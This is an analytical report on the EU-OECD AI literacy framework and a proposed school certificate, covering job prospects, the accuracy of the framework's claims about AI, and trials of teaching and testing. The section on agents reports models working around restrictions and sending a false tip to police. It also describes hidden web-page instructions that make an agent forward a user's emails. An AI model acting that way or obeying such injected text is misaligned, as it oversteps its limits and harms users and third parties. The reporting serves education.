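Teenagers and parents probably care most about this version of the claim, and it has the least evidence. The best-known figure comes from a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, in which 66% of business leaders said they would not hire someone without AI skills. In the same survey, 71% said they would rather hire a less experienced candidate with AI skills than a more experienced one without them.

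Microsoft sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, where people advertise their skills and buy courses, so both have an interest in these answers. The answers also don't commit employers to anything. A manager who tells a survey that AI skills are essential may still hire a candidate who lacks them but knows the customers and lives nearby. If two-thirds of employers had refused everyone without AI skills in 2024, when at most a third of European workers used AI at work, many vacancies would have stayed unfilled.

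Employers seem more relaxed in practice. Cedefop found that workers often learn to use AI on the job. Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Bardak cites on employment, also shows how quickly employers can change workers' behaviour. In 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots did so, compared with 47% of those who weren't encouraged. Encouragement may not explain the whole difference, since employers who are keen on AI may also have keener staff. But if a firm can get most of its workers to use AI by encouraging them, it has little reason to turn away a good applicant who hasn't tried it.

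However, Cedefop also found that people who learn to use AI on the job are not always aware of its limits or of the risks to data and ethics. For example, a trainee in a doctor's surgery can teach herself in an afternoon to summarise letters with a free chatbot. She may never be told that she has sent patients' medical records to a company that has no right to them. Her employer needed her to use AI safely, even though it did not require this when hiring her.

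Safe use is already a requirement for the growing number of people who use AI at work, in the sense that their work goes wrong without it. The idea that employers require it, by testing for it and rejecting those who fail, is mostly a prediction. The surveys support teaching people to use AI safely, in school or at work, but they don't show that a pupil without a certificate will struggle to find a job.

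The certificate could change how employers hire. If only a few pupils have one, it may help them stand out. Once nearly everyone has one, it no longer helps employers choose between most applicants, but they may be wary of the few without one. Some of those could be good workers who were ill on the day of the test or whose school never offered it. The Commission would then have helped create the requirement that the certificate was meant to help pupils meet.

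### If the tools need no training

AI tools may come to require less technical knowledge from their users, as cars did after the days when drivers had to clean their own spark plugs, and to some extent they already have. In 2023 people swapped long lists of tricks for writing prompts, such as telling the chatbot to act as an expert or to think step by step. Most users can now make themselves understood with an ordinary sentence, and current systems ask for clarification when a request is unclear, so a whole term on prompting would have been a poor use of class time in 2023.

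The usual reply is that a tool that is easy to use can still be used unsafely. Drivers no longer need to understand the engine, but they still need a licence, because a car that is easy to drive can still kill someone. Similarly, an easy-to-use chatbot makes it easy to paste in a confidential file.

More reliable tools also make errors harder to catch. Suppose a clerk uses AI to read 200 invoices a day. If the AI misreads one in ten, she finds 20 errors a day and knows why she is checking. If it misreads one in a thousand, it makes about one error a week, and after a month of finding almost nothing she will probably stop checking.

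She may be right to stop. If each check takes a minute, she needs almost 17 hours to find one error. That is too long for a €30 error, but well worth it if the AI has misread a bank account number and the firm is about to send €80,000 to a stranger. To use the AI safely, she has to know which invoices to check, and that requires understanding how payments work, how much money is at stake and who might want to cheat the firm. Her employer could also require a person to confirm every payment above €5,000 by phone. Good rules and well-designed software can replace some of the AI literacy that each worker would otherwise need.

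This objection weakens the claim for routine, low-stakes work, but the claim remains fairly strong where mistakes have serious consequences or where the user alone decides what to do with an answer. The objection also suggests that a certificate for future workers should include few instructions for particular tools and a good deal of guidance on when to rely on them.

### What a 15-year-old's knowledge is worth at 20

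A pupil who was 15 in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, is 20 now. A good lesson on AI at that time might have covered face recognition, voice assistants and recommendation feeds. The teacher could have correctly told her that computers struggled to write a convincing essay and that she could often spot a computer-generated picture of a person by flaws in the earrings.

Some of that lesson would still be useful. Systems that learn from examples still pick up the gaps and prejudices in those examples, and feeds still show people what will keep them watching. The claims about what AI could not do and the tips for spotting fakes became outdated first. Worse, a pupil who learned to look for mismatched earrings might now trust a fake picture because the earrings match.

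Pupils in the first pilot will be 15 in the school year 2027/28. Some will start an apprenticeship the next autumn, but those who go on to a master's degree will not look for a full-time job until around 2035. By then, AI will have had seven or eight years to change, which is as long as the period from 2018 to now. This is the strongest form of Hendrick's worry that the technology moves too fast for any curriculum to keep up.

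The framework partly avoids becoming outdated because most of its competences describe a decision rather than a tool. People will still have to decide whether to accept an AI output in 2035, even if the output is a signed contract instead of a paragraph. But students also need to know how to check an output, and methods of checking do become outdated. In 2021, a fluent text with detailed references was a reasonable sign that a person who knew the subject had written it, but it no longer is.

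What pupils learn thus ages at different speeds:

| What a pupil might learn | How long it probably stays useful |
|---|---|
| Which buttons to press in a particular tool, or which words to put in a prompt | Months to a year or two |
| What AI cannot do, and how to spot fakes by their flaws | A few years at most |
| Which kinds of task suit AI | A few years, but the habit of asking lasts |
| How training data shape results, why companies design apps to hold attention, and why confidential data need care | Probably decades |
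| Reading, arithmetic and knowledge of a subject | A lifetime |

The last row is a serious problem for the jobs argument. If schools choose what to teach by how long it will help someone at work, AI literacy ranks above lessons on particular software but below reading. A stronger argument for AI literacy is that its lasting parts take few hours to learn, so pupils need not give up much else.

The Commission could also treat the certificate like one in first aid, which in many workplaces has to be renewed every few years. A 20-year-old could take a short update before starting a job, perhaps online, covering what had changed since she was 15. At the very least, the certificate should show its date and what the test covered. In 2033, an employer couldn't tell from an undated certificate whether its holder had learned about the AI of 2028 or 2032.

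### If AI does the job itself

The arguments so far assume that people will work with AI, but AI may also do their work without them. Mînzatu herself warned in an October interview with The Wall Street Journal that AI could replace some jobs, including highly skilled ones (Lupu, 2026, *Roxana Mînzatu, interviu în WSJ*). She was in Washington to explain European plans for retraining workers, backed by more than €26 billion. Someone whose job has disappeared needs that retraining far more than a certificate showing that she can use AI safely in her old job.

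So far AI has mostly changed the tasks within jobs. In Cedefop's 2024 survey, about a third of workers no longer did some tasks after AI arrived, around four in ten did new or different ones, and 67% did some tasks faster. These shares must refer mainly to people with AI in their jobs, since only 28% of employees used it. OECD research found similar changes in finance and manufacturing, where about 70% of employers in each sector said AI had automated tasks that workers used to do, and around half said it had created new ones.

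Bardak notes that studies have found much smaller changes in total employment. The Danish researchers found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. But averages can obscure losses among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed American payroll data in 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Other economists attribute part of the fall to higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. But if firms use AI for work that beginners used to do, the first jobs certificate holders apply for are the most at risk.

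As AI becomes more capable, the share of jobs that involve using it can therefore rise and then fall. Consider an invented town with 100 jobs, 60 at desks and 40 in trades, care and shops. At first, 30 of the desk workers use AI, so 30% of jobs involve it. A few years later, 55 desk workers use it, along with ten of the others, such as a plumber who shows it photographs of old boilers. The share is now 65%, so the premise that most jobs will require safe use of AI is correct. Then AI gets good enough to do 45 of the desk jobs alone, and 40 of the 45 people who lose those jobs are competent AI users. Of the 55 jobs that remain, 15 at desks and 40 elsewhere, 25 involve AI, so the share has dropped to about 45%.

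The numbers are made up, and displaced workers would probably find other things to do, some of them with AI. But the example shows why someone who expects very rapid progress should be careful with the jobs argument. Most jobs are most likely to require safe use of AI if it becomes useful enough that most people want it at work but still can't do the work without them.

The 2026 review puts considerable weight on the second condition. Bardak holds that humans are "so far" better at overseeing AI and making judgements. That is a fair description of the evidence in May 2026, when the authors finished the manuscript, but it offers little assurance to someone who will start work in 2033.

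### Judgement and subject knowledge

Even if AI remains an assistant, employers may pay mainly for knowledge of things other than AI. Bardak's review supports this view more than its statement about most workers suggests. According to the review, people need strong expertise in their own field to give AI the framing, oversight and context it needs. The review also reports growing demand for critical thinking, problem solving and social skills where firms adopt AI.

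A physiotherapist, for example, might ask AI for an exercise plan for a patient who has had a knee operation. The plan may look sensible but have the patient bending the knee too far in the second week. A physiotherapist with a certificate in AI literacy would know to check the plan, but she would need to understand knee rehabilitation to see the mistake. A clinic choosing between an excellent physiotherapist who has never used AI and a poor one who uses it well should hire the first and spend a few hours showing her the software.

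Supporters can fairly answer that no school makes pupils choose between biology and AI literacy. A pupil can learn biology and also learn that chatbots make things up, and each helps with the other. The excellent physiotherapist with no AI literacy might trust the plan when she was tired, because it looked professional. AI literacy seems to be most useful to people who already know a lot, which supports teaching it in biology lessons more than it supports certifying it separately.

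Employers will also have to teach some of the safe use of AI themselves, whatever schools do. Bardak finds that workers need guidance on how AI changes the standards and decisions in their own occupation, in addition to general literacy. interface goes further and argues that general instruments such as the school framework are not sufficient for the workplace. For instance, a general test at 15 could not cover what a recruiter who ranks applicants with software needs to know about discrimination law, or what a nurse needs to know about false alarms from a patient monitor.

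### Forecasts and the data that could settle it by 2030

How much the jobs argument is worth depends on the pace of progress in AI:

- If AI improved little from now on, firms would still take years to make full use of what exists. Most desk jobs would come to involve AI, its weaknesses would stay familiar, and lessons from 2028 would still be useful in 2035. This is the best case for the premise, and few people who follow the field closely expect it.
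- If AI keeps improving quickly but people remain responsible for the results, the premise holds too. Workers would then spend less time on prompts and more on setting goals, supervising agents and deciding what to approve. Manage would be the most useful domain for work, and the four aims of the certificate mostly leave it out.
- If AI matches the best human experts in nearly every field by around 2030, as some leading researchers expect, the premise could be correct for only a few years. Pupils from the pilot might finish their education after the period in which their AI skills were worth most to employers. They would still need to understand AI as citizens, patients and customers, so the case for teaching it would have to rest on that.

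The middle forecast seems the safest for schools to plan with, mainly because pupils would still be reasonably well prepared if either of the others came true. It is not a reason to prefer a certificate to good lessons.

Better data on most of this should be available by 2030. The simplest step would be to repeat the AIM-WORK survey with the same questions in all 27 countries and add two questions, about how often people use AI and whether they could do their job without it. If more than half of workers used AI every week, that would confirm that most workers use it. If fewer than a third said they could not do their job without it, it would still be too strong to say that most jobs require AI.

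Researchers could test whether the certificate matters to employers by sending them pairs of made-up applications for apprenticeships and junior office jobs, identical except that one lists the certificate. This method is well established in research on discrimination. Job advertisements would not settle the question, because they leave many skills unmentioned. If the certificate made no difference to interview invitations, the Commission would have to stop presenting it as helpful for finding work. The pupils' own job searches will not provide this evidence in time, since most of the first group will be only 17 or 18 in 2030 and still in education or training.

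It would be even more useful to know whether learning AI literacy at school makes people use AI more safely at work. interface reports that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, has achieved what the AI Act asked of employers. A company with a few hundred apprentices could test this in one autumn by comparing those who hold the certificate with those who don't. All of them would get the same hour of instruction on the firm's AI tool, and after three months the company could count how many in each group had pasted customer data into the tool or passed on a wrong answer. For a fair comparison, it would need to match apprentices with similar school marks, because those who earned the certificate may just be better readers.

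## Is what the framework teaches about AI accurate?

Most of what the framework teaches about AI is still correct in December 2026. It correctly teaches that AI systems invent facts, pick up biases and use a lot of energy, and that nobody can fully explain how some of them reach their results. Its claims about what AI lacks are now the least accurate. Knowledge statement 3.1, that AI lacks critical thinking and originality, would now lead many pupils to underestimate AI. The competences also barely cover AI agents.

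The table covers the main claims that evidence can bear on, which leaves out views about policy such as statement 4.2.

| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The same input can lead to different outputs (3.3) | Holds | Chatbots usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely ones |
| Fabrications can be hard to tell from fact (3.2) | Holds | Chatbots still get a noticeable share of factual questions wrong |
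| AI systems contain biases (2.5) | Holds | The size and direction vary a lot between systems |
| AI needs significant energy, minerals and water (1.5) | Holds | This is true of the industry, but one text request uses very little |
| Some systems are difficult or impossible to explain (3.4) | Holds | Researchers can trace parts of a large model's workings, not all of them |
| Generative AI lacks authentic human understanding (1.3) | In dispute | Much depends on the word "human" |
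| AI lacks ethical reasoning and context (3.1) | In dispute | It gives good advice in some tests and flatters users in others |
| AI lacks critical thinking and originality (3.1) | Overtaken as a description of its work | AI has proved theorems that specialists could not |
| AI learns patterns in data that people selected and categorised (2.4) | Partly overtaken | Much training now works without human labels |
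| No AI matches the versatility of a well-educated adult (glossary) | In dispute | AI beats experts at some tasks and falls short at others |

### Statement 3.1 and the proofs of autumn 2026

According to statement 3.1 in the interactive edition of the AILit Framework, AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" and only simulates them. Four competences are based on this statement. Its sources date from 2016 to 2023. The oldest came out a year before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design used in today's chatbots.

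In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The system found the proof on the third day of its run. Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have read and understood the proof. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has also certified it.

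The model cannot have copied that proof from its training data, because nobody had written it. The philosopher Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished ideas that are new to one person from ideas that are new in history. The proof is new in history, which is the more demanding standard.

In September, three months after co-publishing statement 3.1, the European Commission wrote that generative AI "can generate original content". It may only have meant content that did not exist before, which is true of any new text. But a teacher would still find it hard to explain both statements to a class.

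Defenders of the statement can accept the proofs and reply that performance does not show understanding. In a thought experiment from 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which characters to hand out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand the characters. An AI system might likewise produce a correct proof just by manipulating symbols. *Is it time to treat AI as a creature*, a university preprint, similarly holds that AI is not "a thinking machine in the human sense" and lacks consciousness.

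AI's abilities are also uneven. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt. In October OpenAI posted papers with solutions or progress on 372 of them, less than a tenth. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error. In November the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people, which a teacher could fairly call a lack of critical thinking.

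However, these results support a narrower claim than statement 3.1. A mathematician who made progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime would be famous, and nobody would say she lacked originality because she failed at the other 3,600. Searle's argument can still support the statement if critical thinking requires a conscious mind, in which case AI may indeed lack it. But then a pupil can't use the statement to predict whether an AI system will find the flaw in her argument.

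Few pupils will read the statement that way. A 14-year-old who learns that AI lacks critical thinking will probably conclude that it is bad at tasks that need critical thinking. She might ignore an AI's sound objection to her essay or, years later, its correct warning that two of her medicines shouldn't be taken together. As a voter, she might see little reason to regulate a technology she has learned to regard as mere mimicry. This mistake will harm her more as AI outperforms experts in more fields.

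Some lessons may already lean in this direction. The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026) reports that AI literacy at many schools means helping children see chatbots' flaws. The OECD and European Union report that respondents to the consultation on the framework also wanted more "healthy scepticism".

For now, teenagers are probably more likely to trust AI too much than too little. The EU and the OECD want parents and teachers to correct the belief that AI knows everything and gives suitable advice in every situation. That is sensible, but exaggerating AI's weaknesses is a poor way to do it, because pupils can disprove the exaggeration on their phones in five minutes, and some will then doubt the accurate warnings too.

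The evidence on ethical reasoning is more mixed than the evidence on originality. Dillion and colleagues' *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and thoughtful than answers from the New York Times ethics column. But Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. A model that gives good advice on a stranger's letter may therefore still fail to give its own users honest advice.

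"Context" could mean how much text a system can take in or what information it has about the user's situation. Current systems can take in a long book at once, so they don't lack context in the first sense. But if a pupil's grandfather died last week, a chatbot won't have this information unless someone provides it. The second sense is worth teaching because pupils can supply what is missing.

A better version of statement 3.1 would separate what AI can do from what it is. It could say that AI does original, expert work in some fields and makes basic mistakes in others, that people disagree about whether it understands anything, and that the user remains responsible for the result. The change matters most for the certificate, because if a test asked whether AI can have original ideas and was marked according to the current statement, pupils who answered yes because they had followed news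 about AI would lose marks.

### Describing AI without human terms

Under Engage 2, pupils are to explain AI without attributing human traits to it. The OECD and the EU justify this partly by pointing to teenagers who treat chatbots as friends. They write that AI systems produce their results without consciousness, understanding or intention and cannot form authentic relationships.

Several researchers support such caution. Emily Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper the framework cites, compared language models to parrots that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "knows" and "believes" mislead when people apply them to a system that predicts text. A person who believes that Vienna is in Austria can check a map or travel there, but a basic language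 model has no such contact with the world. This argument is weaker for current systems, which can search the web and run experiments in code, but it still applies to a chatbot without such tools.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the opposite habit, arguing that people may describe a system in terms of beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess computer does well to assume that it "wants" to protect its queen. A description of its calculations would be more exact, but no human could use it to choose a move. Dennett also warned in 2023 against AI that passes for a person, so people can use human terms and still oppose the deception that worries the OECD and the EU.

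Others go further. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, says large language models really do understand. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense.

Research on the internal workings of AI models partly supports both sides. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked a model to complete a rhyming couplet. They found possible rhyme words active inside it before it began the second line. When they suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme word, so it seems fair to say that it planned the rhyme. But when they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do. It had actually combined a rough estimate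 of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. Pupils should therefore be careful about believing an AI system's account of its own workings, even when it sounds natural.

The phrase "creative partner" is not the framework's only inconsistency. According to Statement 1.3, AI lacks "authentic human understanding", which is hard to dispute because AI is not human. The basic level of Engage 2 omits the word "human", so pupils learn that AI has no understanding at all, as if this were settled. Yet according to the glossary of the German edition, machines with neural networks learn from experience "genau wie Menschen" (just like humans). In the same edition, Victor R. Lee of the expert group calls a language model a "Denkpartner" (thinking partner). 15-year-olds will also use human terms for AI, since even specialists do so in a text that advises against it.

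The suggested replacement can also mislead. In the advanced task for Engage 2, pupils explain AI tools by "focusing on programmed processes rather than human qualities". That description suits a thermostat, but nobody programs a chatbot's answers line by line. Engineers write the training procedure, and most of the chatbot's behaviour comes from the training. A pupil who swaps "the AI thinks" for "the programmers told it to" has replaced one misconception with another. Manage 2, however, correctly teaches the difference between rules and learning.

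Teachers would do better to ask what a human term leads people to expect. "The app thinks I'm in Berlin" is harmless because everyone knows how to correct it, but a lonely teenager who says "My chatbot cares about me" may rely on care that is not there when she needs it. A pupil who can explain this difference has learned what Engage 2 is meant to teach, even if she still says that an app "thinks".

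### Invented facts, bias and energy

Recent tests support Statement 3.2, on fabrication. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections, in which 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but in both, readers would have had to check the answers to catch the errors.

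The framework does not explain why AI makes things up. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests of language models reward guessing. A model earns a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". On 100 questions it cannot answer, a model that guesses might get ten right and score ten points, while one that admits it doesn't know would score none. This would be easy to teach, because pupils already know the strategy from multiple-choice tests.

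The claim about bias is also correct, and face recognition, the example in Engage 6, still illustrates it. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that police use to search a database of photographs. The Home Office reported in December 2025 that, at one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office has bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in independent tests, so a gap of that size is not inevitable.

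AI can be biased in ways pupils don't expect. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of equally qualified CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models chose the woman in about 57% of cases and also tended to choose whichever candidate was listed first. The tendency to choose the first candidate has nothing to do with prejudice in society, but it could still keep someone from getting a job. Statement 2.5 is broad enough to include both kinds of bias, whereas the Engage 6 competence covers only biases in society.

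Pupils need to distinguish the energy used by text requests from the far larger amounts used by videos and long tasks for agents. Google calculated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, not counting the energy for training. Google has an interest in reporting a low figure. At that rate, a pupil who sent 20 requests every day for a year would use less than two kilowatt-hours, roughly enough to heat the water for one short shower.

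The total is still large. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all data centres together used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their use to roughly double by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that by September 2026 the computing equipment in the largest AI data centre could draw 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use about as much electricity as two million European households.

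Statement 1.5 is therefore correct, but the classroom tasks for Engage 5 do not mention how few resources a single prompt uses. The framework's question about less resource-intensive alternatives makes sense for a ten-minute video, but for a request to explain photosynthesis, an alternative would save almost nothing.

### How AI learns

Statement 2.4 describes training as finding patterns in data that humans have "selected, categorised and prioritised". This description fits an image classifier that learns from photographs labelled "cat" and "dog". But language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections that nobody has labelled item by item.

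Companies then increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right or the code runs. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn this way to work through problems at length and recheck its steps, without first being trained on human examples of such reasoning. Statement 2.4 mentions only that training "can also involve" reinforcement learning. Pupils who think that AI merely rearranges human texts will struggle to explain how it could prove a theorem that no human had proved.

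The German edition adds a translation error. The English version of statement 1.1 gives "weights and biases" as an example of the statistics inside AI. These are numbers that a neural network adjusts during training, and a bias in this sense is a constant that the network adds to a sum. The German text translates "biases" as "Verzerrungen" (distortions), the same word it uses for prejudice in AI, so a German teacher could reasonably conclude that AI systems work by means of prejudice.

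### The missing agents

Tech Brew's *AI agents* describes an AI agent as a system that carries out tasks for a user and can often plan the steps and use other software. Agents are usually built around a language model. IBM's *What are AI agents?* explains that an agent uses outside tools to get current information and creates its own subtasks to reach a larger goal.

If a pupil wants to visit a friend in Vienna, a chatbot can suggest a train, while an agent can compare the fares, log in to the railway's website and buy the ticket. If the chatbot gets the date wrong, the pupil can notice before she pays, but if the agent makes the same mistake, she may lose the money.

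The glossary defines agents as systems that reason, plan and carry out complex tasks autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with statement 3.1. None of the 19 competences mentions agents. The competences and their tasks deal mostly with chatbots, image generators and recommendation systems. The closest example to an agent is the self-driving car in a task for Manage 4.

Agents can also do things their users never asked for. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken such actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Fact-checking, the focus of Engage 3, would not have helped the police, because the tip had already arrived.

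Two competences could cover agents without a new domain. For Manage 3, pupils already decide which steps of a task to hand over to AI. With an agent, they would also decide what it may do alone, such as searching for trains but not paying. At the advanced level of Manage 4, pupils already set checkpoints and compare progress with their goals. Teachers would only have to stress that a checkpoint must come before any step that is hard to undo, such as paying for the ticket or emailing the whole class.

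Even then, one risk would fit neither competence well. An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden there, such as a command to forward the user's emails, written in white text on a white background. Pupils need to know that an agent can end up acting for someone other than its user, and that they shouldn't give it passwords or bank details it doesn't need. One new knowledge statement could cover both points.

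### How the framework is to be updated

The framework sets no date for a revision and names no body to carry one out. The OECD launch article calls the text "finalised", though the annexes state that AI literacy should continue to respond to new evidence. Durability was one of the framework's design principles, and most of the competences are probably durable, but statement 3.1 needed changing within six months.

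Schools face the same problem with their own rules. Morales, in *Finding Our Way Forward*, describes writing policies for tools that companies will have updated or replaced before anyone approves the policies. Completely revising the framework every year would add to that work.

The OECD and the Commission could instead keep the competences stable and review the 17 knowledge statements every year. Correcting the interactive edition would take minutes once both had agreed on the wording. The Commission has experience with revisions, as DigComp is on its fifth edition since 2013. But a revision every three years would be too slow here. In the meantime, ministries and teachers are free to correct the statements for their own schools.

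## Can AI literacy be taught and tested at 15?

Schools can probably teach 15-year-olds some of the habits that make up AI literacy, such as asking a chatbot a follow-up question when its first answer is too vague. But the evidence comes from small trials of short lessons, and the most relevant one measured the effects after only two days. Testing is easier if the aim is to compare countries, as it is for the OECD's planned test. A certificate has to be right about each pupil, but even a fairly good test would put about one in seven pupils on the wrong side of a pass mark.

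### What lessons have changed

The trial closest to the certificate's age group took place in a French school with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text, why they make mistakes and how to tell whether an answer is good enough. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 from other classes solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers did not tell the pupils that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

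The workshop changed what pupils did. Those who attended accepted the poor prompts 52% of the time, compared with 67% in the other classes. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3. If you picked one pupil from each group at random, the one from the workshop would have the higher score about 62% of the time.

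The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may already have differed in science, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also did not try to teach much of what Mînzatu promised for the certificate, including how to check facts against other sources, notice a chatbot's flattery and decide when not to use AI. The trial is better evidence for Create 3, the competence on directing generative AI, which Mînzatu's four aims do not cover.

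A small trial in Estonia, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), shows that an AI literacy lesson can backfire. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 pupils aged 18 and 19 to read either a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, or a much shorter introduction without the warnings. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for four of them.

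Pupils who had read the warnings accepted wrong advice from ChatGPT 49% of the time, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected correct advice 37% of the time, compared with 19% in the other group. On average, they made the right decision about the advice on 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the others. The pupils who had read the warnings still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

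The text took about four minutes to read, so a term of lessons might well do better. The French pupils also practised with a chatbot, which may be why their workshop worked, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure. The Estonian result suggests that any lesson or test for Engage 3, which covers accepting, revising or rejecting AI outputs, should include many correct outputs, so that pupils can't appear skilled by rejecting everything.

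Such trials are hard to combine into a general answer because researchers mean very different things by AI literacy. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, found that the term covers both undergraduates learning to use ChatGPT and kindergarten children playing with social robots. A teacher of 15-year-olds would learn very little from an average gain across all of these.

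The framework's own lessons still need a trial with pupils. The AI Literacy Framework website describes a consultation on the draft but no such trial, and the final text has been out for less than six months. The consultation could show whether teachers liked the tasks, but not whether pupils learned from them.

Researchers could run a simple trial with a dozen of the framework's tasks and a few classes of 15-year-olds. Erbaş and Topçubaşı (2026), in *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed*, did something similar with younger children. They gave 46 third-graders eight weeks of Lego design problems about AI while 47 others had their usual lessons, and tested both groups before and after. Among other things, they wanted to know whether children could tell machine learning from fixed rules, which is also the subject of Manage 2.

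### Self-ratings and test scores

The easiest way to find out whether a lesson worked is to ask the pupils. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports on one-off workshops in three Australian schools, where 205 pupils answered a survey about their knowledge and confidence beforehand and 163 answered it afterwards. Pupils who say they now understand AI better may be right, but they may also say so because they enjoyed the workshop.

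In a self-rating questionnaire, pupils agree or disagree with statements such as "I can tell when an AI answer is wrong." In an objective test, they answer a question about AI or do something with it, such as finding the mistake in an AI answer. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which 2,765 people did both, and found almost no relationship between the two scores. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If you picked two of these people at random, the one who rated their own AI literacy higher would also have the higher test score about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

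All three studies came from one research programme and tested adults. Verí calculates that the true correlation plausibly lies between slightly below zero and about 0.16, and even the top of that range is far too low to base a certificate on. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found a low correlation among 288 Taiwanese teachers, some of whom overestimated themselves while others underestimated themselves. In the French trial, pupils' attitudes to AI and their trust in it were almost unrelated to how well they solved the problems.

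Questionnaires are still the obvious way to measure confidence, and they may work better when they ask about habits rather than ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire that asks people whether they verify AI answers and reflect on them. People with higher scores were also better at judging claims in a fact-checking task. But nothing depended on their answers. If a certificate did, pupils would have a reason to exaggerate how often they check.

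Objective tests for this age group already exist. One, with 25 multiple-choice questions, has been tried out on 2,390 pupils in grades 7 to 9. An objective test for university students was a better predictor of how well people worked with generative AI than their self-ratings were.

Knowledge questions can go out of date, though. One of the questions for the Taiwanese teachers asks which task calls for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Most people who use a chatbot never see this setting, so someone can use AI very well without knowing the answer. Verí also found no validated test of all the decisions involved in supervising an AI agent, such as how much access to give it and when to stop it. The framework's competences don't cover all of these decisions either, so a certificate based on them probably wouldn't.

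### What MAIL will measure

Each round of PISA tests something new alongside reading, mathematics and science. In 2029 this will be media and AI literacy (MAIL). *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the test will cover. It defines this literacy as what people need to engage "effectively, ethically and responsibly" with digital content, media platforms and AI systems.

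The draft divides this into five areas. The table's last column lists the closest part of the EU–OECD framework for schools, where there is one.

| Area of MAIL | Suggested share of test time | Example of a task | Closest competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse and evaluate | 25% | Check a news story against other sources | Engage 3 |
| Create | 25% | Make a meme with an image editor | Create 2 |
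| Reflect and act ethically and responsibly | 50% for these three areas together | Choose the situations in which to use a chatbot | Manage 1 |
| Access and use | | Set the privacy options on an account | None |
| Participate and collaborate | | Solve a problem in a group chat | None |

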